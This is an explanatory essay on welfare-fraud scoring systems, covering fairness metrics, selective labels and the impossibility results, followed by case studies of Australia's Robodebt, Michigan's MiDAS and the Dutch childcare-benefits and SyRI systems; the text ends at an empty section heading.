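# Benefit-fraud algorithms and the problem of specifying disputed objectives

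## How a fraud-scoring system works and how its fairness is measured

A benefit-fraud algorithm is a computer system that helps a public agency decide which welfare claims its officials should check for fraud or error. Agencies pay far more claims than their staff could check individually, and for a long time they relied on caseworkers, tip-offs and rules of thumb to choose which ones to examine. Many agencies now use a statistical model trained on past cases. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has looked into such systems in five European countries, and governments elsewhere run similar ones.

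Claimants, auditors and journalists have shown that several fraud-scoring systems led agencies to investigate some groups much more often than others. Agencies dropped some of these systems, and courts heard cases about others. Amsterdam tried to build a fair one but abandoned it. Such disputes can arise because an agency has specified a shared aim badly, or because the people concerned disagree about the aim. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the systems work and how to measure whether they treat two groups alike.

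### From a claim to an investigation

To build a fraud-scoring model, developers start with the files of people who claimed benefits in the past. They turn each case into a row of features, which are recorded facts such as age, the number of days someone has lived at an address, or appointments with the welfare office. They also give each row a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict, such as "investigation found an overpayment". A learning algorithm then searches the rows for combinations of features associated with that outcome. Rotterdam's model, for example, consisted of 500 decision trees, which are short chains of questions about a person. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

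A model that never receives a sensitive feature, such as a claimant's ethnicity, may still pick up much of that information from proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for others. For example, skill in Dutch can stand in for ethnicity. The designers of Amsterdam's model knew this and tested its results by group, even though none of its 15 features named gender or ethnic background.

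The model uses the features of each new claim to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely the claim is to contain fraud or error. The agency flags a claim for investigation if its score is above a threshold, which Amsterdam set at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam instead ranked every benefit recipient in the city by score and referred people from the top tenth. A fixed threshold lets the number of investigations vary with the claims received, whereas a ranking always puts some people at the top, even in a year when claimants are unusually honest. Officials choose the cutoff in both cases, and if they lower it, they catch more claims with fraud or error, but more people who have done nothing wrong are investigated.

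An official usually reviews a flagged case before any penalty is imposed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances, which are payments that people can get before their first regular payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the tool, high-scoring requests go to an employee who reviews the information and approves or declines the payment. The employee sees no score and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so the employee cannot assume that every request is suspect. DWP also uses the control group to measure the model's performance. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. A claimant who is refused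 an advance can appeal in the ordinary way or request one again.

Other checks are more intrusive. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. In Rotterdam, investigators on home visits reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors cost some recipients part or all of their benefit. Such a visit is a burden even for an honest claimant who keeps the full benefit, so arguments about fairness are often about who gets flagged.

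### What the labels record

A "fraud" label may record something much less serious than fraud. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overpayment. In fraud, the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably have known that it mattered, and there is evidence or suspicion of intent. Claimant error is the same failure without evidence or suspicion of intent. Official error is the agency's own mistake. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) gives estimates for 2025–26 of £6.8 billion for fraud, £2.0 billion for claimant error and £1.1 billion for official error, so nearly a third of the overpaid money involved no suspicion of cheating.

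The £6.8 billion includes cases where fraud is only suspected, whereas a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a claimant does not send the evidence DWP asks for and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud. It recently stopped assuming this for people who later reclaimed Universal Credit and supplied the evidence, which reduced the fraud estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million.

The labels that models learn from are often cruder than these categories. Strictly speaking, models trained on them predict whether an official will record a problem. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment of its advances tool, a referral counts as correct if an employee refused the payment. A Dutch study, *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*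 (2020), gave the label 1 to anyone who had received a demand to repay unlawful benefit and 0 to everyone else, including people nobody had ever checked. The study also notes that a person's recorded income drops when payments stop after a finding, and that a model can treat this drop as a sign of guilt when it is a consequence of the finding.

An overpayment can appear in the records only if somebody looked for it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the same problem in microlending. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but there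 were no such records for applicants the officers had rejected and the model would have approved. Benefit agencies similarly have files on the people they suspected and almost no information on the rest.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants and 100 faulty claims. Officials check a random half of the claimants in the first district and a random tenth in the second, and find about 50 faulty claims in the first and about 10 in the second. If the builders count everyone unchecked as lawful, as the Dutch study did, the first district appears to have five times as many faulty claims as the second, and officials who follow a model trained on those labels will return there. If the builders keep only the investigated cases, as Rotterdam did, the distortion disappears, but only because the officials in this example picked at random. Real officials follow hunches and referrals, and their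 hunches may be more accurate for some groups than for others.

Random checks are the straightforward solution, and DWP bases its national estimates on them, but they are expensive. For 2025–26 DWP's staff reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, which is too few to break the results down by region. Most agencies therefore have only a rough idea of the base rate in any particular group, meaning the share of the group's claims that are at fault, as far as the labels show.

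### Five ways to compare two groups

Every scored claim falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A true positive is a faulty claim that the system flags, and a false positive is a correct claim that it flags. A false negative is a faulty claim that it does not flag, and a true negative is a correct claim that it does not flag. The common measures of fairness are all ratios of these counts. They differ in which claimants they count, and different people have reason to care about each measure.

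The hit rate, or true positive rate, is the share of at-fault claims that the system flags. Someone who thinks that cheats in another group go unnoticed is complaining about unequal hit rates. The false positive rate is the share of a group's faultless claimants whom the system flags. An honest claimant who asks why investigators were more likely to come to her than to an honest person in the other group is complaining about unequal false positive rates. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are at fault. If precision is lower for women than for men, a flagged woman can object that a flag is weaker evidence of fault in her case than in a man's.

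The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged claimants in a group divided by the total number of claimants in that group, honest or not. A community that feels it bears more than its fair share of needless investigations would cite this measure, and Amsterdam chose to equalise it. Statistical parity holds when the system flags every group at the same rate. People appeal to it when they object that officials watch them more closely than others, whatever the investigations find.

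The measures also differ in the data they require. The share flagged, the precision and the false positive share require only data on the cases that the system flagged and officials then investigated. The hit rate and the false positive rate require the truth about people whom nobody flagged, which brings back the problem of selective labels. DWP compares groups by the share flagged and by precision. Lighthouse Reports had no outcome data by group for Rotterdam and tested statistical parity and a version of it that holds a person's other characteristics fixed. The choice of measure sometimes depends more on the available data than on anyone's idea of fairness.

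### The identity behind the impossibility results

A short piece of arithmetic ties these measures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN claims are at fault and (1 − p)N are faultless. The system correctly flags pN × hit rate of them. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with the right ones: at a precision of 50% there is one wrong flag for every right one, at 80% there is one for every four, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision. Multiply the two to get the number of people wrongly flagged, divide by the number of faultless people, and N drops out:

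false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × hit rate

Chouldechova (2017) set out this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, in work on American criminal courts. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whether a caseworker scores claims by hand or a machine-learning model does.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants. In group A, 20% of claims are faulty, compared with 10% in group B. The system has a hit rate of 60% and a precision of 50% in both groups.

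| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At fault and flagged (true positives) | 120 | 60 |
| Faultless but flagged (false positives) | 120 | 60 |
| At fault but missed (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| Faultless and left alone (true negatives) | 680 | 840 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |
| False positive share | 12% | 6% |
| Share flagged | 24% | 12% |

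An investigator working through these flags would notice no difference between the groups, but an honest member of group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest member of group B. This gap arises without anyone rigging the system, because group A has twice as many claims at fault. At equal hit rate and precision, it therefore also has twice as many wrong flags, spread over slightly fewer honest people.

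A pattern like this set off the modern argument about fair algorithms. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ and precision is equal, some imbalance in the errors is unavoidable.

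If base rates differ between groups, a system cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal hit rates across those groups at a given threshold, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody. Any two of the three can be equal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes this point for the combination in the table, where hit rates and precision can be equal despite unequal base rates, but false positive rates then differ.

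Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without a threshold. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group are at fault. The second is that people at fault have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that faultless people do too. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to human judgement, since it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. An approximate version holds as well. As the tolerated departures from the three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

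Statistical parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that when base rates differ, a score with the same distribution and the same error rates in both groups must carry no information about fault. A score with the same distribution in both groups also can't mean the same thing in each. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. As long as the two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and fail some other test. This is a problem for an agency that hopes to end an argument by adding one more check, though the theorem does not show that the failed test is one anybody would care about.

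These results allow a system to become fairer by two definitions at once, though people often read them more strictly. Lighthouse Reports, for example, overstated them when it wrote in its account of Amsterdam that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose the system in the table had started out worse for group A, with the same 120 correct flags but 180 wrong ones. Precision in group A would be 40% and the false positive rate 22.5%. Removing 60 of the wrong flags would close the precision gap and cut the gap in false positive rates from about 16 percentage points to about 8, without making either group worse off. The measures conflict only once such improvements run out, and a real system may have plenty left. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a way to check for them, even with selective labels. Where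 improvement is demonstrably possible, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no worse on statistical parity.

Better prediction can narrow the gap in false positive rates. If it raised precision in the table to 80% for both groups, with the hit rate still at 60%, the false positive rates would fall to 3.8% and 1.7%, and the gap would shrink from more than eight percentage points to about two. The ratio of the two rates would stay at 2.25, because when both groups have the same hit rate and precision, it always equals the ratio of their p/(1 − p). Whether the system has become fairer therefore depends partly on whether one compares the rates by their difference or their ratio.

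An agency can also shift the inequality to a different measure. Suppose it flags 120 people in each group, and half of those flags are correct. The share flagged, the precision and the false positive share are now equal, and the false positive rates are nearly equal, at 7.5% and 6.7%. But the hit rates now differ, because the system finds 60% of the claims at fault in group B and only 30% in group A. Chouldechova calculated a similar trade-off for COMPAS. Keeping precision equal while matching the false positive rates would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. But if precision may differ by even five points, the range of possible error rates becomes quite large.

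*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allows this kind of tolerance. It reports, in theory and on five real-world datasets, many models that come close to equal false positive rates, equal hit rates and equal precision at once, even with a moderate difference in base rates. Such models can be easier to find when there are few places to fill, which is roughly the case for an agency with few investigators. This does not contradict the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which is restrictive as tolerances approach zero but allows such models at tolerances of a few percentage points. Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the setting. The tolerance needs to be chosen carefully, since 10 points would allow the 15% and 6.7% in the table.

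This arithmetic takes the base rates as given, but selective labels may make them wrong. Chouldechova raises the same worry about reoffending. American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as law-abiding were not. In the invented case of the two districts, the true base rates were equal, but the recorded rates were 5% and 1%. Anyone who put those figures into the identity would conclude that the false positive rates had to differ fivefold, when the difference came from where officials had looked.

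### Misspecified and contested objectives

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that a system works to increase or reduce, and somebody has to specify it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word "misspecification" for a mismatch between the objective a learning system receives and the goal its developers had in mind. In this sense, a misspecified objective is an agreed aim that somebody has written down wrongly. For example, an agency might want to find claimants who hide income, but its developers choose the label "had to repay money", which also covers people the agency overpaid by mistake. The model then learns to send investigators to those people too. Neither officials nor claimants want this, and removing the agency's errors from the label would fix that problem.

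A contested objective is an aim on which the people affected, the agency, the courts or the public disagree. An honest claimant in group A of the earlier table wants the same chance of being left alone as an honest claimant in group B. An auditor wants a flag to be equally reliable in both groups, and wants the agency to find the same share of faulty claims in each. Both have read the table correctly, but with these base rates and imperfect prediction, the agency cannot fully satisfy both. Correcting the code would not settle whose aim should take priority.

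*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes both capturing what users or society intend and dealing with disagreement between stakeholders as problems of specification. These problems need different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives an example from data labelling. When labellers disagree, some of the disagreement may be a legitimate conflict over norms, and a developer who averages it away as noise discards information the system needed.

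A rough way to tell a misspecified objective from a contested one is to show everyone exactly what the system does and the drawbacks of the alternatives. The objective was misspecified if they then agree on the repair, and it is contested if they fully understand each other and still disagree. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a label that combines honest mistakes with fraud. The label may be a programmer's mistake, but it may also be a policy, since an agency that wants its money back has reason to look for both. A claimant who becomes a suspect over a misread form has reason to object.

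## Australia and Michigan: automated accusations that rested on faulty rules

Two of the largest failures of automated benefit enforcement came from fixed rules for working out what people had earned while claiming, and had little to do with predicting who might cheat. The Australian government and the US state of Michigan each used a rule that spread a sum of wages evenly over a longer period. Officials treated the result as proof of an overpayment or, in Michigan, of fraud.

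### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they declared to the department. The tax office had annual figures from employers. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later reconstructed how the department combined the two sets of figures. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the main passages.

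Software compared the employer's figure for a person's earnings over the year with what the person had declared. If they differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, accepted the employer's figure or gave details that failed to explain the gap, the software divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights under review. Whenever the average was above what a claimant could earn without losing benefit, the department recorded an overpayment, and the total became a debt.

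A simplified example shows how someone who owed nothing could receive a bill. Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above $300. A woman is out of work for the 13 fortnights from July to December and truthfully declares no earnings. In January she starts a job at $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned $20,800, which her employer reports against the whole year. Divided by 26, that is $800 a fortnight. This average puts her $500 over the limit in every fortnight she was unemployed, so the department calculates that it overpaid her $250 each time. It asks for $3,250, or $3,575 with a 10% penalty. Using the correct employment dates would have prevented this error, but averaging would still misstate the income of anyone whose shifts varied from one fortnight to the next.

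Before 2015 the department averaged income only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings had been steady. Compliance officers examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes for wages they had earned five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep their payslips.

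According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

### What officials knew

Officials had evidence against the rule before the scheme began. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by averaging with amounts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). People billed the wrong amount may still owe something, so this doesn't mean that 95% owed nothing. But it was a very poor result for a method about to replace manual calculation.

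The same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that said the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that the department would assess income as before and needed no new law. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

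There was another warning in mid-2015, when about 60% of the recipients in a pilot did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. At full scale, most interventions would therefore probably end in inaccurate debts based on averaging. Staff drafted a brief for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but the responsible general manager, Mark Withnell, did not let it proceed. The Royal Commission found that decision-makers judged the scheme's success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved.

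The department's public figures did not reveal the problem either. It announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides were using the wrong measure, because the 80% could include cases where the recipient had never replied and the department had averaged their income. A recorded debt did not prove that the person owed money, just as other agencies' "fraud" labels do not prove fraud.

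In March 2017 the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging was too weak a basis for a debt and therefore unlawful. The department did not appeal but kept averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme at the time. Officials at the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and then gave a false account of how the department had dealt with it.

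The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled social services officials who were helping to prepare the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four of corruption. It sent no case to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

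SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the corruption inquiry also cleared Morrison and blamed the departments for his failure to notice that their advice was misleading. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. These findings are compatible, since a minister can neglect a duty without being corrupt.

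### The Australian court cases

The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund towards an alleged debt. In November 2019 she won a test case in the Federal Court. The government conceded, and the court declared with both sides' consent that averaged income alone could not support the debt. The concession made other debts of this kind indefensible, but it also meant that no judge heard the government argue for them.

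The government then refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action, Prygodicz v Commonwealth, without admitting liability. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the $112 million, which the court approved in June 2021, was interest for some group members and included legal costs. More than half the recipients got settlement payments of less than $300, and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

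The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made thousands of documents public and issued 57 recommendations. Lawyers used the documents to reopen the case, alleging misfeasance in public office. Here that meant officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew it would cause harm or did not care whether it would. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation, on top of the first $112 million. The parties settled before a court could decide at trial whether the allegation was true.

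About 116,000 people have registered for the new settlement. Those who repaid money they never owed can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which could pay much more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The Federal Court of Australia expects the last payments by the end of July 2028.

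### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar calculation, but it accused people of fraud as well as asking for money. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Unemployment benefit depends on the weeks a person is out of work, but employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged those wages across the quarter. Someone who lost a job halfway through therefore seemed to have worked during weeks of unemployment and hidden the pay. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer program decided who had committed fraud and set penalties, often without any employee looking at the case.

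Grant Bauserman collected benefits for about six months up to March 2014. That December the agency told him that he had been ineligible and had intentionally misled it, and it demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. When it eventually reviewed the information he had sent, it found that he had been eligible. It declared its decisions "null and void" and returned the money.

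The state then reviewed the fraud findings from those two years. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first batch, reported in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
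|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is therefore too high for the system as a whole. Across the full review, which left out people who had already appealed, the state reversed about 70% of the findings. Fraud findings were correct 15% of the time when the computer decided alone and 56% of the time when an investigator took part. This suggests that human review helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Human review was still a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the findings involving an investigator were wrong.

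Averaging caused many of the errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued partway through the agency's review of cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice. But by the end of the full review, the state said that most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. In these cases the system had confused an overpayment with fraud, which is a separate mistake from getting the wages wrong.

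Bauserman and others sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating the state constitution in this way. Two dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept the court's earlier test for such claims and, applying it, denied damages in this case. The court was deciding whether the claim could go ahead, so it did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

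The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement covered only people who first lost money after a cutoff date, so some people the state had wrongly accused could not claim. Separately, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million by early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

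### Who was most exposed

Averaging income is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained that the method did not suit people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Australia had amended its benefits law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* points out, but Robodebt then issued debts to people for doing so.

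Reversing the burden of proof probably added a second disadvantage. People who were ill, had moved or struggled with online forms were less able to answer the letters, and the department averaged the income of those who did not reply. The Royal Commission recommended that the government identify which vulnerable groups a compliance programme may affect before starting it. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed that they owed money.

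Much less is known about effects by sex, ethnicity or disability. The Australian settlement groups people by type of debt, and Michigan's review grouped cases by whether an investigator was involved. Neither provides the figures needed to compare false positive rates between demographic groups, so such unequal treatment is possible but unmeasured.

### Was the savings target the real objective?

Averaging looks like a clear case of a misspecified objective. Few people would dispute that an agency should pay what the law provides and recover overpayments. Australian law already specified how to measure income, but the department instead used a proxy that its own analysis had shown to be unreliable. The fix was also fairly obvious. Michigan's reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

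A less charitable reading is that Robodebt did what its sponsors wanted, because their real objective was to save money. The Attorney-General's Department summary gives this reading some support. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the promised savings were impossible without averaging. If the aim was to save money, a more accurate rule would have served it less well, and the dispute was between a government that wanted savings and claimants who wanted correct payments.

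This explains why so many warnings had no effect. It is less convincing as an account of a dispute over the scheme's aim, because nobody openly argued that the state should collect money people did not owe. Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover money that people had no right to, and officials concealed the averaging. Most of Cabinet did not know what it was approving, so its approval cannot count as a considered choice of savings over accuracy. Even if Cabinet had made that choice, Parliament would have had to change the law first.

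The savings target was also a poor measure of savings because it counted money that the government would have to return. The Royal Commission put the total cost of running and dismantling the scheme at $971 million and the net cost at about $565 million, figures that a minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. These figures imply savings of about $406 million, a small fraction of what the government had expected, and predate the 2026 settlement.

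Correct arithmetic would not have settled everything. Some people answered the department's letters with their real earnings and received a debt based on those figures. The 2026 settlement gives them nothing, which Justice Beach considered fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. A few members of the class action objected, one of them arguing that these people had done nothing wrong and had suffered too. Informed people can disagree about how much trouble a government may cause people to recover a real overpayment. The question was even more serious for parents in the Netherlands, where the tax authority demanded back entire childcare benefits over small faults and maintained that the law required it.

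## The Dutch state: childcare benefits, SyRI and student grants

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, officials used a risk model to help decide whose applications to examine. Two other Dutch systems also led to findings against the state. SyRI searched linked government files for signs of fraud, and a short scoring rule helped officials choose which students to visit at home.

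### How the childcare model ranked applications

The Dutch state has reimbursed part of parents' childcare costs since 2005, and by 2020 about 583,000 households received this benefit. A division of the tax authority pays it in advance, works out the correct amount afterwards and reclaims any excess. Paying before checking left the scheme open to abuse. In one case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The division had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political decisions, and this case reinforced that focus.

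In 2013 the division began using a risk classification model, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, to give each new application a risk score from 0 to 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. An employee described a batch of 100, while the division said it used a threshold of 0.8 and topped up the selection with the next highest scores. The official handling a case could not see which indicators had raised the score, but could hold back the payment and ask the parents for documents.

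One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. It did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, though the division's director said this alone could not produce a high score. Surviving documents show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

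Nationality had some bearing on eligibility for the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that a less intrusive method was available and that distinguishing by nationality was discriminatory because it had no objective justification. The division, however, removed the indicator because it found in 2018 that nationality no longer helped to predict which applications were incorrect. Before then, a developer who cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to keep it.

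Officials also used nationality outside the model. In July 2013 they requested monthly data on the nationality of all applicants, hoping to spot sudden increases that might point to organised fraud. In two later cases they followed up a tip by looking up all applicants of a particular nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory too. It also ruled that the division should not have kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, because it did not need them. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it held no such records and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Two years later the director conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The junior finance minister accepted the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

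### How small errors became large debts

A high score led to a check, but other rules determined the consequences of an error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes these rules, drawing on *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the December 2020 report of a parliamentary committee. If parents had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely, the tax authority could reclaim everything they had received and stop future payments. Officials could label parents as fraudsters however minor the error. If those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. It used the €3,000 limit only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

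These rules made each other worse. Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on childcare. The state reimburses up to 96% of this for a low-income family and 33.3% for a high-income one, so the poorer family receives €11,520 and the richer one about €4,000. Each family then pays €100 too little of its own share. A proportionate rule might reclaim about €100, but under full repayment each family owes everything it received. Only full repayment puts their debts over the €3,000 limit, and if an official has labelled the families as fraudsters, they then count as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

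The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. This requirement rewarded large recoveries whether or not the accusations were right, much as the savings target did in Australia. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

The model therefore caused only part of the harm. If the authority had picked parents at random, it would still have demanded full repayment from some of them over small errors. If it had reclaimed only the amount in error, the biased model would still have subjected foreign parents to more delays and paperwork, but far fewer of them would have been ruined. Some parents came under scrutiny without the model, because the tax authority's organised-fraud team usually started from a childcare provider it suspected. Amnesty International also attributes only part of the harm to discrimination.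 It argues that the effects of the model and the repayment policy compounded, because the model gave foreigners higher scores and the policy fell hardest on people with low incomes, who often belonged to ethnic minorities.

The parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. The government was also compensating about 70,000 children. These totals cover all victims of the benefits system, whatever led officials to investigate them.

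The nationality indicator looks like a misspecified objective, since the model used nationality when the relevant criterion was lawful residence. Full repayment is harder to classify because the strictness was intentional, but that does not mean anyone had decided that a missing signature should cost a family €11,520.

### How SyRI linked government files

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), let public bodies pool their records and search them for contradictions. Dutch agencies had been doing this on a smaller scale for years. In a project that began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. An amended law gave SyRI a formal legal basis in 2014. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation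 in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. A separate agency merged their files and replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes. It then compared the records with a risk model, a list of indicators each worth a number of points, with more points for unlikely circumstances. For example, a person on social assistance might have told the tax authority about a bank account but not the welfare office. The agency decoded the records that scored above a threshold and sent them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who decided which people or companies deserved investigation. The minister then issued a risk report on each of them and could keep it for up to two years.

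The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any kind of personal data that would not qualify.

Between 2008 and 2014, agencies used SyRI or a forerunner in 22 projects, and 19 of the 21 they completed targeted particular neighbourhoods. Five more projects followed from 2015, in places including Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants objected that officials would find more irregularities in these districts because they searched there (as in the earlier example of the two districts), which would confirm the districts' bad reputation.

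### What the court decided about SyRI

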